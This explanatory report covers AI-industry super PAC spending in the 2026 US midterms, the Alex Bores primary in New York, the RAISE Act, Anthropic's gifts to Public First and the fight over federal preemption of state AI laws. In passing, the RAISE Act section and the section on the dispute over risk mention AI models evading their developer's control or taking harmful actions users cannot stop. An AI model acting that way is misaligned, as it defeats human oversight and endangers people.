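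Public Citizen's figures suggest that most of the corporate money in such combined totals came from crypto. Based on federal filings through March, *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) attributed $189 million to crypto corporations and $60 million to AI and Big Tech, so crypto supplied about three-quarters of the two sectors' money. Of the $60 million, $50 million went to Leading the Future, and the remaining $10 million is far too little to include Meta's state budget.

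The group later raised its total for all corporations to $650 million. Public Citizen (2026) listed the main recipients of the newly reported money as the betting industry's Win for America, the Koch network's Americans for Prosperity, and MAGA Inc., so the increase is little evidence that AI money grew.

CNBC counted only AI groups, reporting on July 9 that the two largest networks had raised more than $200 million. The groups themselves supplied the totals, which were $125 million for Leading the Future by the end of 2025 and $80 million for Public First by the end of June. These figures are six months apart, and Public First had grown quickly, since it told ABC News (2026) in early April that it had raised around $50 million. The two networks were also spending against each other in some races. Their combined total shows how much money both sides had raised for the fight over AI policy,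 but it overstates what the opponents of stricter rules had by about $80 million.

CNBC reported fundraising separately from spending, which it put at $44 million or more through June. The Next Web (2026), a European technology site, cited CNBC the same day in saying that AI "spending runs into the hundreds of millions". In CNBC's analysis, the two networks had raised that much but spent only about a fifth of it.

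Two other accounts are clearer because they keep the categories of money separate. *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a New York Times report from the end of May that the same two networks had spent nearly $24 million and promised over $100 million more. In June, an NPR report published by the public radio station WYSU (2026) used a tally of federal filings by OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money. The tally showed that Leading the Future had received more than $75 million, compared with the $140 million the network claimed, and had spent $23.5 million.

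Foreign outlets also reported the larger story. According to Futurism, the Financial Times described new technology-backed groups as spending hundreds of millions to shape how voters think about AI regulation. The two groups Futurism then described reach $200 million only if Leading the Future's $125 million is added to a $75 million fundraising goal at its opponent, Public First. In Argentina, Kopecki's *De las criptomonedas a la IA* (2026) grouped AI with crypto and online betting as the industries behind record corporate funding. A Spanish-language Radio France Internationale story, republished in the Dominican Republic as Acento's *EEUU* (2026), said the AI giants were pulling out their chequebook ("sacan la chequera") to influence the vote.

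By late summer, the industry's side could claim about $315 million: $140 million for Leading the Future, $65 million for Meta, $100 million for Innovation Council Action and $10 million for California Leads, a super PAC that Meta created with Google. The last sum may overlap with Meta's own budget. Counting only money that donors had reportedly paid, the total was at most about $151 million, including $75.85 million for Leading the Future. That group had already spent much of its money and had about $31 million left in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge later found in federal records that Leading the Future and Public First had together spent $50.7 million on the primaries.

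## Alex Bores and the charge of hypocrisy

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries, $21.3 million of it on a single candidate, Alex Bores, according to Sledge. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was running for Congress in the state's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in central Manhattan. He had sponsored one of the first state laws on AI safety, and in November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target. Common Dreams reported at the time that the law was the reason. But the network's best-known advertisement against him was about immigration and his old job at Palantir, which one of the network's own backers had co-founded. Bores lost the June primary to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher.

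### The RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires these companies to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

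Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 72 hours, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private citizens no right to sue.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company had to comply with it during the primary. CNN's February story gave March 2026 as the effective date because the original version would have taken effect 90 days after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. She signed that version on December 19, 2025, and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

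The amendments changed the bill's substance as well as its date. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul had proposed replacing the whole bill with the wording of a weaker California law, and that legislators then negotiated some stricter measures back in. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* called the result "severely weakened", apparently at the request of the same Silicon Valley figures who were now funding the campaign against Bores. If so, the industry had won much of what it wanted on this law before most of the attack money was spent, so the spending is easier to understand as a warning to other legislators than as a fight over the act.

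### The Palantir advertisement

In December 2025, Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent nearly $120,000 on its first advertisement, which attacked Bores for supporting AI regulation. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that the group spent $326,000 in January on a second advertisement, for television and the internet. The second advertisement was about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose operations in New York had caused an outcry on the left.

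The advertisement's narrator said Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE", according to the transcript of the episode *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* of The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast. The advertisement also included the line "ICE is powered by Bores's tech" and showed his LinkedIn page.

The attack was partly true. Bores had worked at Palantir as a data scientist and led a team there, and City & State found that his time at the company overlapped with its ICE contract. But he says he never worked on that contract, and that he declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he worked on. He is named on a 2018 patent for a database system, which his campaign says Palantir used to read big banks' loan records for the Justice Department. Palantir did not answer CNN's requests for comment.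 There is therefore little evidence that he built technology for ICE beyond the fact that he worked at Palantir. Ezra Klein, the podcast's host, told listeners that apart from the job at Palantir, the attack was "not what you might call true".

Bores says he quit in 2019 because of the ICE contract. City & State pointed out that the controversy over it began well before he left. That doesn't contradict him, since people often take time to resign, but the evidence for his motive is mainly his own account.

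Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to the television stations, calling the statements "false and defamatory". It also accused the super PAC of buying the airtime late on a Friday so that stations could not pull the ad over the weekend. US broadcasters must run candidates' own ads uncensored but may refuse a super PAC's, so the stations could have dropped this one. Think Big kept the ad on the air. Josh Vlasto, speaking for the super PAC network, replied that Bores should disclose everything he had worked on at Palantir and what the company had paid him.

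The message could work even on a voter who disliked its sponsors. The New York Times columnist Michelle Goldberg wrote that the advertisement might have made her think twice about Bores if she lived in the district (*A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs*, 2026, as titled on QOSHE).

### Who was being hypocritical

Think Big accused Bores of hypocrisy for calling to abolish ICE after working for Palantir, one of the agency's contractors. Bores and his defenders said the network was the hypocritical one, because its backers included Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Trump supporter. Bores told CNN that "they profited off of it" and were now using the money to lie about him.

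Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican arm, and not to Think Big. The filings support him, since all of the $250,000 from Lonsdale's company went to American Mission. City & State called this "a technical distinction", which is fair because the lead super PAC funds both arms, so a gift to one leaves more for the other. But Bores overstated Lonsdale's role. Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee* quotes him telling Fast Company that Palantir's co-founder had "started a Super PAC" to attack him, when Lonsdale was one of several early backers and a small one.

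The case for hypocrisy is stronger against the donors who paid for the advertisement. The Brockmans and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz supplied nearly all the money, and they had also given to the super PAC of the president whose deportations the advertisement condemned. Donors can disagree with a president on immigration and support him for other reasons. But the network's stated aims have nothing to do with ICE, so it is hard to believe that concern about deportations motivated the advertisement.

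Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* reported that the advertisements were also starting to irk Palantir employees, citing two current and three former ones. A former Biden administration official told the magazine that the attacks were "almost certainly" a response to Bores's AI legislation. The current employees had no obvious reason to defend a man who was telling voters that he had left their company on principle, although five people are a small group and former colleagues may simply like him.

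### Why the network opposed him

Leading the Future gave a policy reason for opposing Bores. Vlasto said Bores's legislation would hand control of AI to "Albany bureaucrats" to please his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters", and that the country needed national solutions instead. In June the network told The New Republic, in a statement for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and that it wanted a transparent national framework.

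Someone could sincerely hold that view and still run a misleading advertisement. But Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, WYSU reported, and the network did not attack him. The reason may be tactical, since Lasher was the rival most likely to beat Bores and attacking both men would have wasted money. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, offered another explanation in Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. He said the network's message was that politicians who lead a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets. On that reading, the network attacked Bores because he had led the push for regulation.

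Bores agreed. "They're targeting me to make an example of me," he said in TechCrunch's *AI companies are spending millions*.

### His replies in January and February

In January Bores mostly tried to turn attention from Palantir to the donors. He compared their spending to a venture capital investment and told NOTUS that one side was saying nobody should regulate AI at all, which made for "a pretty easy conversation". That overstated the position of the network, which wanted a single light national rule. After the ICE advertisement he attacked "AI Goliaths" and "AI oligarchs", and called his district "ground zero" for a movement against them.

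By February Bores was building his campaign around the fight. On February 12 he released an eight-point plan for federal AI policy that would restore the independent safety testing in the RAISE Act's original text and apply it nationally. It also called for talks with China and other AI-developing countries, and for a kill switch in case development turned catastrophic. Bores told Transformer it was "the national message, period", and that Democrats had struggled on AI because nobody had given them a clear position. He also said that Think Big's advertisements ran so often that he saw them on the television at his local deli.

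Bores's campaign told City & State in January that it regarded the attacks as a net positive. Bores had taken the same position from the start, telling WIRED in November that he wanted to thank the super PAC for its "partnership" in raising the issue. Allies encouraged this response, including the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, which had called the attacks "a badge of honor".

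### The spending on each side

Most of the money came after those replies. Think Big reported in a notice to the FEC (2026) that it had spent $1.22 million in the district that year as of February 13. A later notice to the FEC (2026) put the figure at $6.46 million in early June, and the campaign against Bores ultimately totaled $8.16 million, according to Transformer. The critics who made him their main example in February had therefore seen less than a fifth of the final total. Bores had said the network was committed to spending at least $10 million against him, but it spent less.

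Bores's supporters started later than his opponents and spent more. *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* reported that Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, began with $450,000. Transformer found that it had spent $3.01 million by June 4. Crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had spent $1.90 million, and a smaller group, Dream NYC, had spent about $580,000. Anthropic employee Daniel Ziegler supplied $290,000 of the roughly $400,000 that Dream NYC raised through March, according to Transformer's page on the group.

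Published totals for the race differ by several million dollars between Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026), which gives figures that Politico compiled.

| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $21.3 million for both sides together | – | Leading the Future and Public First only |
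| Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | Credits all the support to Public First |
| City & State | About $8 million | About $18 million | Adds Larsen's super PAC |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | All AI-safety super PACs |

Accounts agree on how much was spent against Bores because one committee, Think Big, spent it all. Subtracting its $8.16 million from Sledge's total of $21.3 million leaves about $13.1 million for Public First. That is plausible, since Axios reported that Jobs and Democracy took in about $13.3 million from its parent groups between April and June, the quarter of the primary. Stan's figure of $15 million is nearly $2 million higher. Larsen's super PAC had spent about that much by early June, so the most likely explanation is that Stan counted Larsen's money as Public First's.

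The $18 million and $19 million totals exceed the spending described so far by $3 million or $4 million. Dream NYC accounts for some of the difference, and Citation Needed (2026) lists at least $285,000 in June from another group, Guardrails Alliance. Larsen's group was also still buying advertisements in the last week. These sums do not cover the full difference, but late spending by the smaller groups probably explains most of the rest.

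The best estimate for the whole race is therefore $26 million to $27 million, with more than twice as much spent for Bores as against him. Sledge's $21.3 million is the right figure for comparing the two networks. Rogelberg's article attributes the $27 million to two AI companies, but some of it was Larsen's, and neither company's own money is known to have gone into the race.

None of these counts includes the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed in support of Lasher. Together, his contribution and Think Big's spending come to about $18 million that helped Lasher directly or indirectly, roughly as much as the super PACs spent for Bores.

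### Whether the attacks helped him

Fundraising seems to be the strongest evidence for Bores's claim, because state assembly members rarely attract so much national interest. Transformer reported in February that three quarters of his campaign donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy AI-safety advocates. By early June, employees of five large technology companies had given him about $357,000. Anthropic's staff gave a little over half of that, but employees of OpenAI, whose president was paying for the attacks on Bores, also gave $57,500.

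Some of those donors would have supported Bores anyway, as the author of the RAISE Act. The super PAC money is easier to connect to the attacks, because Jobs and Democracy cited the attacks as a reason for entering the race. Its spokesperson told The New Republic that the other side was trying to "end" Bores's political career in retaliation for the act.

The polls did not settle whether any of this won him votes. In March, each side's super PACs gave Transformer a survey of the district and claimed that their advertising was working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that the results were starkly different and concluded that the effect of the $2.55 million spent by then was still very unclear. Neither survey is much use as evidence, because both sponsors wanted to look effective to their donors.

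The support also opened Bores to attack. Fortune (2026) reported that in a June 4 debate, Lasher said Bores was telling voters only "half the story" by talking about the AI money spent against him, and suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology donors on his side. Bores had warned about AI money in politics for months, but by primary day he was receiving more of it than anyone else in the race.

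On June 23 Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores took 35 percent, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11 percent. This was a respectable result for Bores in a field with two better-known candidates, but City & State had already described him and Lasher as the frontrunners in January, when Think Big had spent less than half a million dollars. The attacks probably brought Bores money and attention, but there is no clear sign that they increased his support.

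### What one primary can show

Bores lost by four points, a margin small enough that the advertisements against him could have decided the race. If they moved slightly more than two voters in every hundred from Bores to Lasher, Bores would have won without them. But the roughly $18 million spent on his behalf may have kept him from losing by much more. Both campaigns ran in the same district at the same time, so the vote totals cannot separate their effects.

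Lasher had many other advantages. Hochul and Nadler, who was retiring from the seat, had both endorsed him. He campaigned on housing, affordability and his long experience in Democratic politics, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Kovacevich doubted that AI was a top priority for voters, and it ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey.

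AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin suggested why Leading the Future had not celebrated Bores's defeat: "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Another possible explanation is that the network had little to celebrate. It had spent $8.16 million to stop Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, but the winner, Lasher, supported it too. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

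Heavy spending did not guarantee victory in this race, since the side with more AI money lost. The result is weaker evidence about deterrence, which was probably Leading the Future's main purpose. Bores (2026) argued in The Nation a week before the vote that a win would prove to other politicians that "the spending can be withstood". His defeat cannot prove the opposite, given everything else that helped Lasher. But a state legislator deciding whether to write an AI bill may not look that closely. The act's lead sponsor faced months of attacks and lost, while a co-sponsor whom the network left alone won the seat. A cautious politician could conclude that it is safer to vote for such a law than to be its lead sponsor.

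## AI-safety advocates and their rival fund

Public First, the network that backed Bores, promises to help politicians whom the industry might attack for sponsoring AI bills. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded it in November 2025 with a goal of raising $50 million. On June 30, 2026, a week after Bores lost, they announced they had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Carson said in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

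### The founders and their network

Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules. Stewart has worked with the AI team of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, and said its approach took inspiration from the administration's AI plan.

Their network is structured much like Leading the Future's. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third super PAC, also named Public First, works with both parties. The main difference is that a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, heads the network instead of a super PAC. Most of the network's money therefore goes first to an organisation that does not have to name its donors.

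Public First wants AI developers to tell the public how they manage risks, and wants legal protection for employees who report dangerous conduct. It supports limits on AI chip exports and targeted rules against the most serious near-term dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, but its proposals do not include a pause in AI development. It opposes any federal override of state AI laws unless Congress passes a strong standard of its own.

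### Why Carson expected the industry to fail

Carson made his main argument on January 30, the day Leading the Future announced its $125 million. He told NOTUS that AI was a technology "everyone has a view on", so the industry could not "co-opt a complacent public". The implied comparison is with crypto. Few voters cared how Congress regulated it, so a politician could side with the industry with little political risk. AI affects jobs, children and electricity bills, so a politician who sides with AI companies may have to explain why to voters.

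Opinion polls support the first half of this. In a Gallup survey that Wright cited, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed as a result. But AI ranked low among voters' priorities in the Blue Rose survey, so these views may not affect how they vote. Leading the Future could also avoid the problem by advertising on other subjects, as it had against Bores.

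Carson's second argument was addressed to the AI industry. He told Wright that Public First was "saving AI from itself", because a hands-off policy would produce a public backlash and people were "already sharpening their pitchforks". If he is right, AI companies should want moderate rules now to avoid harsher ones later. Stewart could not remember a single conversation about electricity bills in his 12 years in Congress, but he expected candidates to be asked about them in 2026 and thought they would need a substantive answer.

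### Anthropic's $20 million and its limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, became Public First's best-known donor on February 12. The company's founders had left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety. Anthropic (2026) said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards, that time to get policy right was running out, and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

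Reporters wrongly assumed that Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First was campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) said Anthropic would spend it on backing candidates, and Bloomberg's headline made the same assumption. Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First from using the gift to influence federal elections, which neither organization had mentioned before. Transformer said the mistake probably helped Public First, which looked like a match for Leading the Future as long as people thought a fast-growing AI company was paying for its campaigns.

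The restriction may have been legally necessary. Federal contractors may not give to federal candidates, parties or political committees, and the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Before the gift, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* had warned that a contractor could get around the ban by paying a nonprofit, which could then fund a super PAC. Craig Holman of Public Citizen told the paper that earmarking money for this purpose would still be illegal, but that the FEC rarely acted. Anthropic earmarked its money to prevent that use, and disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the contractor ban.

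Even so, the gift may help Public First's election work by raising the amount the nonprofit can spend on politics. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep political activity below half of its spending. Each dollar of Anthropic's money spent on public education would therefore let the group spend almost a dollar from other donors on elections.

Anthropic's employees face no such restriction. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, and five colleagues gave another $2.15 million in June, according to Citation Needed's profile *Public First*. Together they gave nearly two-thirds of the $4.9 million the profile lists for the super PAC.

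### The advertisements and the July gift

Public First launched its first ads on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that one ad in Tennessee praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor, for her bills on children's online safety and a national AI framework. Another supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wanted to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. The group was also preparing a questionnaire for candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general about their positions on AI.

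A larger campaign began in northern New Jersey on February 23. *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (New York Times, 2026) reported that Public First Action spent $300,000 on advertisements about Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic co-chair of a House commission on AI. The advertisements opened with pictures of smiling, AI-generated women on social media and urged viewers to tell Gottheimer to oppose a bill that would stop states from protecting people against AI scams. Because they asked viewers to call a congressman rather than vote, Anthropic's gift could probably have paid for them.

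The script included the line "New Jersey families come before Big Tech's bottom line." Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* pointed out that this was awkward for a group whose only disclosed corporate donor was a technology company worth $380 billion.

On July 21 Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million for Public First Action, bringing its total to $40 million. It said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election, a broader restriction than the one it had described in April. It had also concluded that transparency alone was "insufficient", and asked for independent testing, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Its main evidence was its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating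 system and web browser.

Public First announced a $15 million campaign for Republicans the same month. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* named Byron Donalds as one of four members of Congress the campaign featured for supporting AI safeguards. Leading the Future was already backing Donalds for governor of Florida. The two networks' goals may have been closer than their advertisements suggested, or both may have wanted good relations with a likely winner.

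### "Doomer" policies and the dispute over risk

Leading the Future replied that the safety camp exaggerates the danger. The network's strategist, Jesse Hunt, asked in Wright's article "how doomer do we get here" and how restrictive the proposed policies would be. A "doomer" expects AI to end in disaster. Hunt feared that policymakers who accepted this "fringe ideology" would stunt an industry in which the United States leads the world.

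Others on the industry's side had made a related charge about money. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, the White House adviser, had blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the funding for hundreds of pro-regulation groups to a few rich donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. The charge has some basis, since several of Public First's named donors have ties to that movement. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI says the same of the funders of Transformer, the publication that has reported most closely on both networks (reported in Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*). But 80 percent of Americans want AI rules, and a few donors could hardly have persuaded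 that many people.

The two sides disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm would come from guarding against one. Safety advocates think advanced models could help someone build a biological weapon or take harmful actions that users did not intend and could not stop. Harm on that scale might be impossible to undo, so they want rules in place before anyone can be sure the danger is real. Leading the Future's side sees the drawbacks of regulation as more certain than the benefits. They think strict rules could delay useful products and drive work abroad, and that if China took the lead, the most powerful systems would belong to a government not bound by American law.

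Both positions are reasonable, and a person could accept the safety advocates' view of the risk while rejecting a particular rule. "Fringe" poorly describes what Public First requested in February, since reporting requirements and whistleblower protections are ordinary in other dangerous industries. But Hunt's question about how restrictive the policies would get was also fair, since by July Public First's largest known donor wanted to go well beyond disclosure and let governments block a product's release.

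### Corporate money on both sides

Some critics objected to both networks. The Nation (2026) described an "AI lobby" that had copied the pro-Israel group AIPAC by spending heavily on primaries. Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* quotes the New York Times calling the contest "effectively a proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Molly White, the independent researcher who runs Citation Needed, told Michigan Public that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies, which were both planning to go public.

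Adam Kovacevich, the trade group leader, thought Anthropic had started the fight. In 2024 the company tentatively supported an amended version of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed, and it later endorsed other state bills. Without that support, he told Rogelberg, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." He may be right about the lobbying, but Leading the Future put money into elections before Anthropic did.

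The more serious accusation is that Anthropic wants rules because they would help its business. Sacks called this regulatory capture, 404 Media reported. Anthropic answered that good policy would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. Exempting small companies weakens the usual version of the charge, in which a large firm supports rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large firms. A company that already tests its models carefully would have less to change than a competitor that does not, and chip export controls would hold back Chinese rivals.

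Public First answered that its support went well beyond one company. Carson had spoken of a "diverse coalition" when the network launched, and he told CNBC in July that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also given. Federal filings confirm this only in part. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) found $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee but just $5,000 from OpenAI's staff, compared with more than $3 million from Anthropic's. Anthropic's first gift made up a quarter of the $80 million Public First claimed by the end of June. The rest may well have come from a broad coalition, but Public First will not name the donors.

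The "proxy war" label also oversimplifies Leading the Future's side. OpenAI gave nothing to its super PACs, and about two-thirds of their money came from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI and many other companies. Kofsky (2026), in *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms*, quoted a more cheerful view from David Primo, a professor at the University of Rochester. He said big companies have always tried to shape regulation, but this time they disagreed with one another and were taking the argument to voters, which "might actually be democracy functioning really well". His view is less convincing because voters could not see who was paying.

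### How the networks compare

The table shows both networks as of the end of June, except for Leading the Future's claimed total, which is from April. The spending figures come from CNBC and the cash figures from Axios. Public First's other amounts combine Axios' reporting with the gifts that Citation Needed lists.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total claimed | More than $140 million | More than $80 million |
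| Outside gifts to its super PACs from named donors | $75.85 million | About $4.3 million |
| Transfers from its nonprofit to its super PACs | None reported | About $18.5 million |
| Spending on House and Senate races | More than $24 million | $20 million |
| Cash in its super PACs | At least $31.5 million | About $2.1 million |

Leading the Future had more money than Public First, and its super PACs, at least, were more open about their donors. About four-fifths of the money in Public First's super PACs had come through the nonprofit, with no donor named. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* called this ironic for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

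In April Transformer had also suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money. But by the end of June Public First had spent almost as much as Leading the Future. It spent the money on 11 races, compared with Leading the Future's 29, and more than half went on Bores. Its super PACs had almost no money left by then, but its nonprofit may have had more. The nonprofit could still have put at most about $37 million into elections, which is the $80 million minus the named gifts, the transfers and Anthropic's restricted $20 million. It had probably spent some of that on other things.

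The two networks were closer on policy than their attacks on each other suggested. Both wanted some safeguards, including protection for children online. Josh Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act in its final, weaker form, and Carson accepted that a "comprehensive federal approach" could legitimately replace state laws. They disagreed mainly about how much Congress should require first.

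Some of Public First's candidates made the two funds even harder to tell apart. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Public First's Republican arm had spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a House candidate in Texas. She wanted uniform national rules and hoped to enact President Trump's AI framework, which calls for Congress to override state laws deemed too burdensome. In a comment on Transformer's article about transparency, a reader promoting the newsletter One Thousand Means complained that Public First was funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" and alienating possible allies on the left by entering contested primaries.

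## Defenders of state AI laws

Leading the Future wants one national rule for AI, and critics in the states concluded that it existed to stop them from making their own. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign website opposing the fund, accuses the fund's donors of trying to "ban all state AI laws". Josh Vlasto, one of the fund's leaders, denied to CNBC in July 2026 that the group was against state laws, citing its support for the amended RAISE Act. The critics are largely right about what the fund wants from Congress, but the pressure that stopped state bills in 2026 came mainly from the White House.

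### What a federal law could void

Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed an AI bill with nearly unanimous support. The bill would require developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies, according to Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, an Associated Press report. If Congress barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, Illinois could not enforce that requirement, even if Congress created no audit rule of its own.

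A federal law can set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws. Only a ceiling would give the fund the uniform rule it asks for, because under a floor companies would still face tougher requirements in some states than in others.

### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws through President Trump's 2025 budget bill, which at one stage included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025 (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). AI companies and startup investors had supported it, according to Jenkins (2025, *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*). Leading the Future launched about eight weeks after the Senate vote.

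*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill in November, and that Trump promoted the idea on social media. That attempt failed too. The fund did not exist during the first attempt, but by the second its nonprofit, Build American AI, had announced plans to advertise for federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

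Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to fight state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The White House said the order would spare state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

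An executive order cannot void a state law by itself, so the administration had to win in court. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days later that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to each federal move since.

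In January 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn was proposing to write Trump's order into law as part of a much broader set of AI rules, according to National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). On March 20, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan draft on June 4. It would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could void three state laws on developers of the most advanced models. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft.

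### Replies to the fund

Few state lawmakers responded directly to the fund. Two who did were Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and former Google employee, who co-lead a national AI task force of state legislators. "America wins on AI by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses," they told Jenkins in September 2025. They were responding to three new super PACs: Leading the Future and two funded by Meta.

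Alex Bores, who belonged to the same task force, said in April 2026 that the attacks on him were meant to scare off both state and federal regulation. *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026), an Associated Press story reprinted by Broadband Breakfast, quoted him and also described an older form of pressure, lobbying. In it, Priestley compared her experience to "running around against an army of full-time lobbyists" and said that 166 of Vermont's 482 registered lobbyists had weighed in the year before on her data privacy bill, which the governor vetoed.

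In June 2026, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the industry's super PACs were spending so much "because they want to write the rules in their favor", according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). She was talking about the whole industry, including Meta.

### Opposition to preemption itself

Most of the best-known objections from the states were aimed at Washington, not the fund. In late 2025, before Trump signed his order, Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts* gathered statements from legislators of both parties. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, said Congress was considering a moratorium "in the interest of the world's richest companies" and at children's expense. Matthew Bierlein, a Michigan Republican, defended his state's law that bans AI-generated sexual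 images of real people and lets victims sue. Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in South Dakota's Senate, thought ordinary people would lose representation if decisions moved to Washington.

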